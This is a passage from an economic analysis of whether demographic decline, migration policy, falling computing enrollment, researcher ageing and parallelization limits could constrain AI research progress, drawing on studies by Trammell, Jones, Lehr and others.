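Trammell (2026) has since objected to the idea that large numbers of AI researchers would make progress explode. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress up by the same proportion, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to build and test one improvement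 before designing the next.

In his model, the effective amount of research is the available research labour or the amount that current technology allows to work usefully in parallel, whichever is smaller. If a field can use at most 100,000 researchers at once, a million AI researchers achieve no more than 100,000 would. Parallel work is limited because some experiments have steps that must be done in order, and because a million researchers need a way to avoid repeating each other's work. Tools that coordinate teams of AI agents can raise the limit, but someone has to invent them first.

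What happens after AI automates research then depends on how fast that limit rises:

- **At least as fast as effective research labour.** The limit makes no difference, and the standard prediction of an explosion stands.
- **More slowly than research labour but faster than technology in general.** Progress still explodes, but later.
- **Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may make progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

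Nobody knows which of these is right. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

AI systems that do research may be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others have learned, without years of training, and can share their results. But they also tend to produce similar ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse.

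The objection matters much more for an explosion than for replacing missing people. If a field once employed 10,000 researchers productively and now has only 7,000, it evidently has room for AI to do the work of the other 3,000. Even in Trammell's least favourable case, ordinary exponential progress continues. The limit could become a problem if effective research labour has to keep doubling every year or two, as Todd's argument requires. The limit does not seem to be holding back progress yet, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

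### Simulations in which AI does not make up for population decline

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) challenge this case more directly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*. They simulated economies in which AI helps researchers while the population grows or shrinks, and concluded that AI alone may not keep the production of ideas accelerating.

Their main model has two kinds of knowledge, AI algorithms and everything else, each of which makes researchers in the other field more productive. They set β at 3.1 for ordinary knowledge and at 0.4 for AI, basing the AI value on semiconductor industry data. They set λ at 0.8 for both. The table shows the long-run growth rates they found.

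| Yearly change in population | Ordinary knowledge | AI algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| +1% | +1.6% | +5.2% |
| −1% | −1.6% | −5.2% |

AI speeds up economic growth when the population is growing, but it does not keep growth going when the population is shrinking. If the boost from AI grows too slowly, it cannot make up for a workforce that shrinks forever.

The negative growth rates are misleading, though. In the paper's equations, researchers always add some knowledge and nobody forgets any, so knowledge cannot shrink. The equations imply that growth fades towards zero, as in Charles Jones's model.

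The path to that outcome matters more for AGI. When Almeida and colleagues simulated the United States through this century, with population growth falling from 0.5 percent a year to −1 percent, AI knowledge grew explosively for about ten years and then slowed. At the end of the century, it was still growing by 9 percent a year and ordinary knowledge by 2.6 percent. Even in this pessimistic model, AI progresses rapidly for many decades despite population decline.

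The long-run result also assumes that ideas in AI get harder to find. When Almeida and colleagues assumed instead that each new algorithm makes the next one easier, growth could explode even with a shrinking population, depending on where the economy started. The paper cites a study by Klüppel and Knott that found no sign of ideas running out in the American economy, but the better-known estimates behind the β of 3.1 found the opposite.

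The largest limitation is that people remain essential in this model by assumption. Almeida and colleagues set AGI aside as science fiction, so their AI only ever multiplies what researchers do, and with no researchers there is nothing to multiply. If AI can carry out research projects from start to finish, the relationship changes from multiplication to addition:

effective researchers = people × uplift + AI researchers working alone

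If the uplift is 1 and 10,000 people work alongside AI systems that do the work of another 100,000, losing 30 percent of the people reduces the total work done by less than 3 percent.

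## Where future AI researchers will come from: births, degrees and migration

Progress in AI will depend on human researchers until AI systems can carry out research projects alone. Becoming an AI researcher takes school, a degree, often a doctorate and sometimes a move abroad, and most people choose something else along the way. Changes in how many people complete these steps can affect the number of researchers more than a change in births, and they take effect sooner.

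### When smaller generations reach 25

The table gives births in millions, as counted by the national statistics offices, and the year in which each generation turns 25.

| Country | Born 1990, 25 in 2015 | Born 2000, 25 in 2025 | Born 2010, 25 in 2035 | Born 2023, 25 in 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.9 | 17.7 | 15.9 | 9.0 |
| United States | 4.16 | 4.06 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| Germany | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
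| South Korea | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

The number of people turning 25 in China fell by about a quarter between 2015 and 2025. It will stay roughly level until the early 2040s, then halve within a decade. In South Korea the number is now falling steeply, because births dropped from 640,000 in 2000 to 497,000 in 2002. Births in the United States peaked in 2007, so the number of 25-year-olds there will keep rising until about 2032. In Germany the number will reach its low point in 2036.

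The United Nations estimates that births in India peaked at about 29 million a year around 2001 and have since fallen to about 23 million. The people born around the peak, probably the largest generation India will ever have, are now about 25.

China's university-age population was about 23 percent smaller in 2024 than in 2015, but the share enrolled in higher education rose from 40 to 60.8 percent, according to the education ministry. The number of students therefore grew by about 17 percent (0.77 × 1.52 = 1.17). Higher enrollment rates cannot make up for the next decline, because even if every child born in 2023 enrolled, they would fill fewer places than students did in 2024.

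In Germany, too, student numbers grew while generations shrank, partly because more students came from abroad. South Korea has little room to raise the share of young people who go to university, since about seven in ten of its young adults already have a degree, and its student numbers have been falling for more than a decade. India has the most room to raise that share, since fewer than three in ten young Indians were in higher education in 2021–22.

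These totals cover all subjects, though, and AI research needs only a tiny part of them. Even a country where every young person already goes to university can train more AI researchers if some students switch from law or business to computing.

### From 4 million births to 1,103 doctorates

In the United States, that part is tiny. Most people who earned an American doctorate in 2024 were born in the early or mid-1990s, and the table follows roughly that generation. The middle rows use Department of Education counts. The last row comes from *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, an annual census by NCSES, the government's statistics office for science.

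| Step | Year | People | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | around 1994 | 4,000,000 | |
| High school graduates | 2012 | 3,400,000 | 85% |
| Bachelor's degrees in computing | 2016 | 64,000 | 1.9% |
| Doctorates in computing, citizens and permanent residents | 2024 | 1,103 | 1.7% |

About one birth in 3,600 led to a computing doctorate. If births had been 10 percent lower, 2.1 percent of high school graduates would have had to take a computing degree, instead of 1.9 percent, to produce the same number of graduates. Much bigger changes happen for reasons other than demography. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of bachelor's degrees in computing rose from 64,000 to about 108,000, although the number of people reaching graduation age stayed about the same.

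The table leaves out students on temporary visas, who earned 61 percent of the computing doctorates awarded in the United States in 2024, or about 1,700. Jauregui-Volpe reports in *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering* that of 44,450 visa holders who earned science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019, 32,650 were still in the country in 2023. If computing follows the same pattern, foreign graduates add about 1,270 new computing PhDs a year to the American workforce, more than Americans do.

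A change in migration can therefore reduce the number of new computing doctorates as much as a long decline in births, and much sooner. American births fell by 17 percent between 2007 and 2023. Other things being equal, that would mean about 180 fewer computing doctorates a year in the United States, but not until the early 2050s. The number of foreigners starting doctorates in science, engineering and health fell by 16 percent in 2025. A fall of that size in computing would mean about 200 fewer doctorates a year by the early 2030s.

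### Why fewer Americans are studying computing

The share of students who choose computing is falling fast. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), which draws on a panel of American colleges, reports that computing enrollment in autumn 2026 was 12.4 percent lower than a year earlier at four-year colleges. It fell by 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent among graduate students. Business Standard's report on the same release put the two-year loss at 18 percent for undergraduates and 27 percent for graduate students. The graduate figure may be a little high, since the Clearinghouse's yearly falls of 14.0 and 10.4 percent compound to about 23 percent. The gap probably arises because the sample of colleges differs.

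Falling births cannot explain this, because students were still going to university but choosing other subjects. Total undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6 percent, and enrollment among 18-year-olds, the group a shrinking generation would affect first, fell by only 0.7 percent. Enrollment in health subjects grew by 6.2 percent at four-year colleges.

The usual explanation is that AI has made it harder to get a first job in programming. Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20 percent since 2024. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions AI-driven uncertainty about technology careers, along with the cost of study and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. The timing fits and students have an obvious reason to react this way, but nobody has separated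 the effect of AI from that of a general slump in technology hiring. At graduate level, fewer foreign students are arriving as well.

Some of the students missing from computer science have moved to closely related subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* counts nearly 80,000 students in data science and data analytics by autumn 2025, though these subjects were added to the official list only in 2020. A data science degree prepares students for AI research about as well as a computer science degree does.

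The fall will also take years to reach AI research, and its effect there will be weaker. A student who started in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030 and could finish a doctorate around 2035. The people most likely to give up computing are presumably those who wanted a secure job as a programmer, whereas those who might do frontier research could earn some of the highest salaries in the world. There will also be enough places if demand returns. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes how universities expanded to meet demand that has since fallen.

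The worrying case is that AI does junior programmers' work well but still cannot do research without people. Students would then avoid computer science because AI could do that work, and laboratories would be short of the researchers they still needed. The shortage would begin in the early to mid-2030s, when Todd also expects laboratories to run out of recruits.

### Doctoral students and the money to pay them

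Doctoral numbers look healthy if one counts everyone enrolled. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports that American universities had about 315,100 doctoral students in science, engineering and health in 2025, the most the survey has recorded. Computing doctorates also rose. NCSES counted 296 more in 2024 than in 2023, an 11 percent increase, and computing's share of all American doctorates grew from 2 to 5 percent over two decades.

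The number of new doctoral students is a better guide to the future than total enrollment, which mostly reflects earlier intakes because a doctorate takes five years or more. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), the survey behind Quinn's article, found that the number of people starting a full-time doctorate fell by 9.9 percent in 2025. Among visa holders, it fell by 3,841, or 16.2 percent. If intakes stayed that low, total enrollment would shrink by about a tenth within several years.

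A one-year drop in enrollment may not last. The number of visa holders starting doctorates fell from 19,348 to 13,429 during the pandemic, recovered almost completely the next year, and reached 23,204 by 2023. In 2025 it was about 19,900, still slightly above the pre-pandemic level. But fewer visa holders started master's degrees in 2025 than in 2019, about 41,400 compared with 47,610.

Part of the fall was among citizens and permanent residents. About 27,000 of them started a doctorate each year from 2017 to 2023. If the same number started in 2024, about 1,200 fewer started in 2025, a drop of around 4 percent. Research funding is a likely reason. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many grants and proposed to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Universities usually pay doctoral students in these subjects, often out of research grants, so a department that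 does not know whether its grants will continue has good reason to admit fewer students.

It is also unclear how much companies want typical new doctoral graduates. In every broad field of science and engineering, a smaller share of new doctoral graduates had a definite job in 2024 than in 2023. In computing, the share going into temporary university research posts rose by 6 to 8 percentage points. These figures are hard to reconcile with a general shortage of researchers. AI laboratories seem to be short of a particular kind of researcher, and more doctoral graduates would help only to the extent that some of them are of that kind.

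### How far migration to the United States has fallen

Stanford HAI reports, using Zeki's data on AI authors and inventors, that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year.

The headline is about people moving in, but the accompanying chart shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Stanford HAI does not specify which of the two fell by 89 percent, and net flow can fall much more sharply than arrivals. Suppose 500 people used to arrive and 264 to leave, for a net gain of 236. If 350 now arrive and 324 leave, the net gain has fallen by 89 percent, to 26, while arrivals have fallen by only 30 percent.

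The US net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 by 2025. These figures appear to be monthly averages for each year, because all the published values are multiples of one twelfth. The table converts the 2025 values into people per year.

| Country | Net flow in 2025, people | AI authors and inventors in the country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +312 | 220,520 |
| Saudi Arabia | +37 | 3,430 |
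| Germany | −29 | 48,520 |
| Canada | −85 | 31,450 |
| India | −203 | 50,460 |

In 2025, the United States still gained more people through migration than it lost, but its net gain had fallen sharply, to 0.14 percent. At the peak, the yearly gain was about 3,900 people, or 1.8 percent of the number it has now.

The latest figures are probably too low. Zeki gets career histories from public profiles, which people often update months after they move. Until they do, Zeki counts them in their last known country, so a researcher who moved from Bangalore to Seattle in 2025 may still be counted in Bangalore. According to Stanford HAI's appendix, a 12-month average reduces the resulting volatility, but it cannot restore missing moves. Late updates hide both departures and arrivals, which pushes the net flow towards zero. However, they could explain the whole 80 percent fall only if Zeki were missing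 four fifths of the latest moves, which seems too many.

Zeki also does not cover people in China, so it probably misses much of the movement between China and the United States. The fall extends beyond the United States. Stanford HAI finds that both arrivals and departures are declining in most regions, so researchers are increasingly staying where they are. India's trend is almost the opposite of the American one. One chapter of the Stanford report describes India as turning from an exporter of talent into a net importer, while another gives it the largest net loss of any country in 2025. Both can be roughly right if India is still losing researchers, but far fewer than before.

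### What has changed in American visa policy

Student numbers suggest that the fall is at least partly real. The number of foreign graduate students fell by 15 percent in autumn 2026, according to *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026). The number of new foreign students of all kinds also fell by 15 percent, after a fall of 18 percent the year before. In a survey about the causes, 88 percent of universities named problems with visa applications, 70 percent named travel restrictions and 60 percent named students choosing other countries.

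Several changes in policy have made it harder to come or to stay:

- **Work visas.** In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, for applicants outside the country.
- **Length of stay.** Foreign students used to be able to stay until they finished their degree. The Council of Graduate Schools' *2026 International Flash Survey Brief* (2026) describes a rule that replaces this with a fixed term of four years, which is shorter than most doctorates. In its survey, 78 percent of institutions expected fewer international applications as a result.
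- **Work after graduation.** Optional practical training lets foreign graduates work in the United States for a limited time. The number of people on it fell by 6 percent in autumn 2026, after growing by 14 percent the year before. The government stopped processing applications from some countries for months, and has proposed that universities pay at least $70,000 for each student who applies.

Some of this will not last. Opponents have challenged several of the restrictions in court, and Quinn links to a November 2026 report that a judge had vacated limits on international student visas. First-year undergraduate applications from abroad were also 9 percent higher than a year earlier.

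China and India are the most important sources of foreign students for the United States. They supplied more than half of its foreign students in 2024–25 (Deccan Chronicle, *US Student Visas to Indian, Chinese Nationals Decline Sharply in 2025*, 2026) and nearly half of the temporary visa holders who earned American doctorates in 2023 (NCSES, *Nearly Half of 2023 U.S. Doctorate Recipients with Temporary Visas*, 2025).

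### Where researchers from China and India work

More of China's AI researchers now stay at home. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the think tank MacroPolo, recorded where authors at the NeurIPS conference had earned their first degrees and where they worked. Between 2019 and 2022, the share with a first degree from China rose from 29 to 47 percent, and the share working there rose from 11 to 28 percent. The share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent. About 5 percent of the group had a first degree from India. Almost all of these graduates worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 one in five worked in India.

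Most Chinese-educated researchers who had already settled in the United States have stayed. Of 100 leading researchers with undergraduate degrees from China who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to a later Carnegie Endowment study. The main change is in where the next generation starts its career.

### Losses to one country and losses to the world

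*China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, warns that American policy is encouraging scientists to leave for China and elsewhere. This matters a great deal for which country builds AGI first but much less for when it is built, because a student who is refused an American visa can study in Toronto, Munich or Beijing, leaving the world with as many researchers as before.

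Talented people born in poorer countries may produce less research, however. *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (Kenny, 2023) cites a study by Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule of people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. Those from low-income countries went on to publish 35 percent fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries with the same scores, and other researchers cited their papers less. Some had left research. If moving to a richer country closed the publication gap, it would raise a talented person's output by about half (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54).

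The American net gain was about 3,600 people smaller in 2025 than at its peak. If all of them would otherwise have come from poor countries, and each produces 35 percent less by not moving, the world loses the equivalent of about 1,250 researchers a year, or 0.24 percent of the 523,000 AI authors and inventors in Zeki's count. This rough estimate is too high, because many would have come from Canada or Europe, where they can work almost as well.

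The loss could be larger at the frontier, because frontier research is concentrated in very few places. The United States produced 50 of the notable models of 2025 and China 30. Someone who cannot move to California may be unable to join a leading laboratory unless it has an office nearby. If one in ten of the 3,600 would have joined one, the frontier workforce would miss out on 360 recruits a year, or 3.6 percent of the rough estimate of 10,000 frontier researchers. That is small compared with the 26 to 100 percent a year by which Todd thinks this workforce has to grow.

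Migration may also decline even if visa rules don't change. Kenny notes that people emigrate most from countries with an income of about $10,000 per person. By 2050, more than 70 percent of the world's people will live in countries richer than that, so fewer may want to leave. But those countries will also have better universities and laboratories, so people will have less need to leave.

### How much talent goes unused

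If many people who could do AI research never get the chance, births can fall a long way before the world runs out of researchers. Differences between countries are one sign that there are many such people. Zeki counts about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people in Switzerland and Singapore, 65 in the United States, 58 in Germany, 22 in Italy and only 3.5 in India. The fivefold gap between Switzerland and Italy is presumably too large to be explained by differences in ability.

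Recruiting more women could also increase the supply of AI researchers. Based on first names, women make up an estimated 28 percent of AI authors and inventors in the United States, 22 percent in Germany and 18 percent in Japan. Stanford HAI finds that women's share has hardly changed in nearly every country since 2010.

The table shows estimates of how many people three changes would add to Zeki's 523,000. The first estimate assumes that enough women join to match the number of men, and that no men leave.

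| Change | People added | Doublings of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| As many women as men in all 21 countries | 246,000 | 0.6 |
| United States, Germany, Britain, France and Italy reach Switzerland's rate | 350,000 | 0.7 |
| India reaches Italy's rate | 275,000 | 0.6 |
| All three | about 1.2 million | 1.7 |

The Swiss rate is an ambitious target, because Switzerland and Singapore are small, rich countries that attract researchers from elsewhere, and not every country can do that at once. Zeki's count also depends on which kinds of work it includes. By this count, South Korea has only about 12 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, but it grants more AI patents per head than any other country. Some of the apparent reserve may be people who already do AI research that the count leaves out. On the other hand, the table excludes China, Africa and most of Latin America and South-East Asia.

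Jones's evidence on inventors suggested that even the richest countries waste talent. Kenny adds that American children from the richest 1 percent of families are ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Kenny therefore thinks that giving people a fairer chance to innovate could do more for long-run progress than anything else, and could keep it rapid for perhaps centuries. There are signs that more people are getting that chance. Between 1985 and 2015, patent applications per person in developing countries rose from 1 to 25 percent of the rate in rich countries, although China accounted for much of the rise.

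If all three changes happened, the pool would be a little over three times its present size. That would be enough to offset a two-thirds fall in the number of young people, a larger fall than any forecast predicts for the world this century. But a workforce that doubles every two years would use up the reserve in less than three and a half years. The reserve would also take years to become available, since a girl in Bihar who gets a better mathematics teacher in 2027 will not be doing research before the 2040s.

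## Whether an ageing population produces fewer new ideas

Even if the number of researchers doesn't fall, their average age may rise, and many people suspect that older researchers have fewer new ideas. That suspicion mixes three claims: that individuals become less inventive with age, that fields led by older researchers are slower to accept new ideas, and that older populations want fewer new products, which would give firms less reason to invent them. For AI, the first two claims are about researchers, and the third is about everyone who might use the technology.

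### The age of great achievement

In *Age and Great Invention*, Benjamin Jones (2008) collected the ages at which almost 550 Nobel laureates and 286 notable inventors did their most important work. They did 42 percent of this work in their thirties, 30 percent in their forties and 14 percent after 50. Only 7 percent had their breakthrough by age 26, as Einstein and Dirac did.

The average age at discovery rose by about six years over the 20th century, or by about eight after adjusting for field and country of birth. Part of this rise reflects an older population. If there are more 50-year-olds, they will make more discoveries, even if people of each age are as inventive as before. Jones separated this effect from changes in how productive people were at each age by comparing American innovators with the age structure in the American census. The ageing population explained about 40 percent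 of the eight-year rise, and changes in productivity at each age explained the rest.

Great innovators typically began productive work at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000, and their peak moved from about 30 to nearly 40. Innovators past middle age did not become more productive over the century, so they did not make up for the lost early years. Jones calculates that an innovator's lifetime potential fell by about 30 percent.

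People seem to become less inventive with age, but only gradually and from around 40. The decline may start earlier for ordinary researchers. *Publish or Perish*, a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles by Yu, Marschke and colleagues, found that the quality of a scientist's research falls throughout their career. The fall is easy to miss because abler scientists keep publishing for longer, so the older authors who remain are unusually good.

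### The growing burden of knowledge

Jones thinks innovators start later because they have more to learn first. The world wars are a way to test this because they interrupted people's training. Future laureates who were between their first degree and their doctorate when a war broke out finished the doctorate about two years late. Those at this stage when the Second World War began also made their great discoveries two to three years later. They apparently had to make up the missed training before they could contribute.

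Physics is the exception that best supports this explanation. Physicists made their discoveries at younger and younger ages until the late 1920s, while they were replacing much of the old theory with quantum mechanics. During that period, young physicists had less to learn before they could do original work. Once the new theory was complete, the ages began to rise again.

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, also from 2008, Jones found a similar trend among ordinary inventors. Their age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team behind an American patent grew from 1.73 people in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999, and inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. Inventors trained for longer but had narrower expertise, so the total amount to learn must have grown.

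Narrower expertise makes inventors depend on each other. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture of the first microprocessor but did not know how to turn it into a working chip. They needed the help of Federico Faggin, who was perhaps the only person in the world who knew how.

This burden has little to do with birth rates, since it would grow even if the population's average age never changed. It is also one reason ideas get harder to find, so estimates of β already include it. If a forecast uses such an estimate, subtracting more for longer training would count the same effect twice.

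### Whether older scientists resist new ideas

Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, followed 1.1 million scientists with careers of at least twenty years and found that the age of the work they cite rises by about one month with each year of their career. Someone twenty years into a career cites work only about 20 months older than a beginner does. Fields with more scientists who had been publishing for at least twenty years also took up fewer new topics. Ageing usually came before the slowdown, but Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show it was the cause.

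A later version of this research appeared in *Science* in May 2026 and covered 12.5 million scientists. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, summarizes its main result: with age, scientists get better at connecting existing ideas but become less likely to replace them. The study measured replacement with the disruption index:

D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

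For a given paper, *i* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only its references. If later authors stop citing the older work, the index, *D*, is close to 1, which is taken as a sign that the paper has displaced that work.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object to the index because authors choose references for many reasons. A paper can score 0.33 from only three later papers, two that cite it without its references and one that cites both. The country results are also odd, with Iraq and Nigeria ranking first at an average of more than 56 percent of papers scoring above zero. China reaches only 26.9 percent, although its scientists have been publishing for about as long. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may partly reflect authors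 replacing international references with local ones.

They also doubt the study's evidence on retirement. From 1994, American universities could no longer make professors retire at 70. The references in American papers then became older relative to those in British papers, but the difference was statistically significant in only two years and amounted to about 0.3 years.

These are serious objections to the disruption index, but other evidence does not depend on it. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019) analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were also more likely to do so. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that set off the current boom in neural networks, had such a team. Alex Krizhevsky, the paper's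 first author, was a graduate student. Geoffrey Hinton, its last author, was in his mid-sixties and had worked on neural networks through decades when most of the field preferred other methods.

The decline also varies widely between scientists. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, studied 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years. Those who kept moving into new fields were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as specialists were at the start of theirs. The study uses the disputed index, and people who change fields may simply be more adventurous. But if changing fields helps, AI research has an advantage, because many of its researchers come from physics, mathematics or software engineering.

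### What happens when leading scientists die

The physicist Max Planck claimed that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die rather than change their minds. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, comparing each scientist's subfields with similar ones whose leading figures were still alive.

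After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and outsiders published more. An earlier version of the paper put the increase in outsiders' articles at 8.6 percent. The newcomers drew on different literature, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the star, not because the star controlled grants or journals.

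This supports Planck's claim for biomedicine, although it concerns the influence of a few eminent people more than the average age of a field. The study warns against applying the result to sciences organized differently. AI researchers can often settle a dispute by training a model and measuring its performance, so a famous opponent may be less of a deterrent. But such a test takes compute, and senior people at a large company decide who gets it.

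Experienced researchers also help new ideas spread. According to *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, a study of biomedical research, other scientists take up the ideas of mid-career researchers most often, because those researchers know more people. Young researchers' ideas do best among their close contacts, many of whom are also young and more open to new ideas.

### Older workers as customers for new technology

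Ageing could reduce invention even if researchers stayed just as creative. A 60-year-old worker has only a few years left to benefit from learning a new technology, so firms with older staff may buy less of it. In *Innovation in an Aging Economy*, Lehr (2023) tests this in the United States, where the share of 25- to 64-year-olds who were under 45 fell from 63 percent in 1990 to 50 percent in 2010.

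Lehr compared changes in American commuting zones over each decade from 1980 to 2010. Young workers move towards inventive places or away from expensive ones, so Lehr, like Acemoglu and colleagues, relied on past births. The births serve as an instrumental variable, meaning that they affect an area's age mix but should affect invention only through it. Lehr used them to predict what each area's age mix would have been if nobody had ever moved.

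When the young share fell by one percentage point, the share of workers in research and development fell by 0.217 points. Patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 0.092 per 1,000 workers. The effect on unweighted patents was not statistically significant.

Lehr then asked whether R&D jobs disappeared because there were fewer people of the ages that do most research. That explained only 15 percent of the fall. People of any given age becoming less likely to work in R&D explained 89 percent, and the interaction between the two effects contributed −4 percent. Lehr concludes that firms wanted less research. Another possibility is that research teams need both young and experienced people, so older researchers lose their jobs too when young ones are scarce.

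Evidence from exports favours Lehr's explanation. When the young share fell by one point in the countries an area's industries exported to, R&D employment in the area fell by about 0.1 points, even though workers in those countries were very unlikely to have joined its laboratories. Ageing in the countries those industries imported from had no such effect. But ageing countries such as Japan may also have bought less because their economies were growing slowly.

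The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The estimate based on births is almost nine times as large as the one from a simple comparison. If it applied to the whole 13-point national decline, R&D's share of employment would have fallen by 2.8 points. Lehr warns against this calculation because firms may have moved research from older areas to younger ones. An estimate that includes changes common to the whole country gives a fall of less than 0.4 points.

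Lehr's results are hard to reconcile with the finding of Acemoglu and colleagues that low birth rates were associated with higher productivity. Both can be true if ageing reduces invention overall but directs more of the remaining invention towards automation, which would favour AI. However, the two studies contradict each other on wages, since Lehr finds that wages rise when the workforce gets younger.

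Weaker demand for AI among older workers is probably a small problem. During the 1990s, workers aged 55 and over were about 15 percentage points less likely to use a computer at work than those aged 25 to 29. If the gap is the same for AI, another 13-point shift in the workforce from the younger group to the older one would lower the share of workers using AI by only about 2 percentage points.

### Why AI researchers stay young while the population ages

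Most staff at the leading companies joined recently. Based on the companies' growth since late 2023, at least 83 percent of OpenAI's employees in March 2026 had joined within the previous 28 months, and at least 94 percent of Anthropic's employees in June 2026 had joined within about the previous two and a half years. These figures cover all staff and count experienced people from other laboratories as recent arrivals. Many researchers can also start early because they do not need a doctorate, and they have less old work to catch up on. Cui and colleagues found that computer scientists cite work that is about 7 years old on average, compared with 13 years for mathematicians.

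Researchers in a fast-growing field are young on average because more people join each year than the year before. The table assumes that everyone joins at 27 and leaves at 67, and that growth has been steady for decades.

| The workforce doubles every | Average age | Share with under ten years in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30 | 97% |
| 3 years | 31 | 90% |
| 8 years | 37 | 60% |
| Never (constant size) | 47 | 25% |

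This calculation does not use the age of the general population. A field that takes a rising share of a shrinking generation can stay young while the country ages. The real average age is probably higher than in the table, because some recruits arrive from other fields in their thirties or forties.

### What happens if hiring stops growing

Suppose a workforce that has been doubling every two years stops growing. Almost nobody is close to retirement, so if nobody left for other work, the laboratories would have no vacancies and the average age would rise from 30 to 40 in a decade. If 5 percent left each year and were replaced by 27-year-olds, the average age would reach about 37. If the laboratories instead kept hiring the same number of people each year, the workforce would more than quadruple in ten years and its average age would be about 34.

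None of these ages is alarming, because Jones's great innovators peaked at nearly 40. AI researchers may peak somewhat earlier if they start earlier, but the decline after the peak is gradual. If hiring stalled around 2030, as Todd fears, ageing would therefore do little damage before the 2040s. Progress would slow much sooner because the number of researchers had stopped growing. The field would also lose its steady supply of newcomers. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) finds that teams with many beginners tend to produce more disruptive papers, although this finding too depends on how well one can measure disruption.

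### Whether AI tools help beginners or replace them

AI tools could reduce the burden of knowledge by explaining unfamiliar work or supplying a missing specialist's skills. Engineers in Hoff and Mazor's position today might get from an AI system some of the help they needed from Faggin. Researchers who analysed 41.3 million papers found that scientists who use AI become research leaders 1.4 years earlier than those who don't, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. If AI caused the whole difference, it would reverse about a sixth of the eight-year delay that Jones found over the 20th century. But the scientists who adopt AI may be more ambitious ones who would have advanced faster anyway.

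The same tools may leave beginners with fewer chances to learn. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* notes that scientists who use AI publish with fewer co-authors. Perhaps this is because AI does work they would once have given to a student. Employment of young software developers has already fallen. People learn which ideas are worth testing by doing routine work such as running experiments and fixing code. A laboratory has little reason to pay for that training if AI does the work more cheaply and a competitor can hire the person once they are skilled.

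Someone who starts a first research job in 2027 would be an experienced researcher by the mid-2030s. Cuts to junior posts could therefore worsen the shortage that falling computing enrollment may cause around the same time, unless AI can do experienced researchers' work by then.

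## Whether researchers or compute limit AI progress

A laboratory that loses researchers still has its chips, so each remaining researcher can run more experiments. If compute can substitute for researchers, a shortage of researchers slows progress only a little as long as companies can buy more chips. If each is nearly useless without the other, the scarcer one limits progress. Losing researchers would then barely slow a laboratory where people wait to use chips, but it would greatly slow one with chips to spare.

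### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same amount of research at the lowest cost will increase its compute per researcher by σ percent. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, the company needs them in a fixed proportion, like taxis and drivers.

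The standard formula keeps this elasticity constant:

research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is the compute for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. Research effort replaces R in the idea production function. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function K^γ × L^(1−γ).

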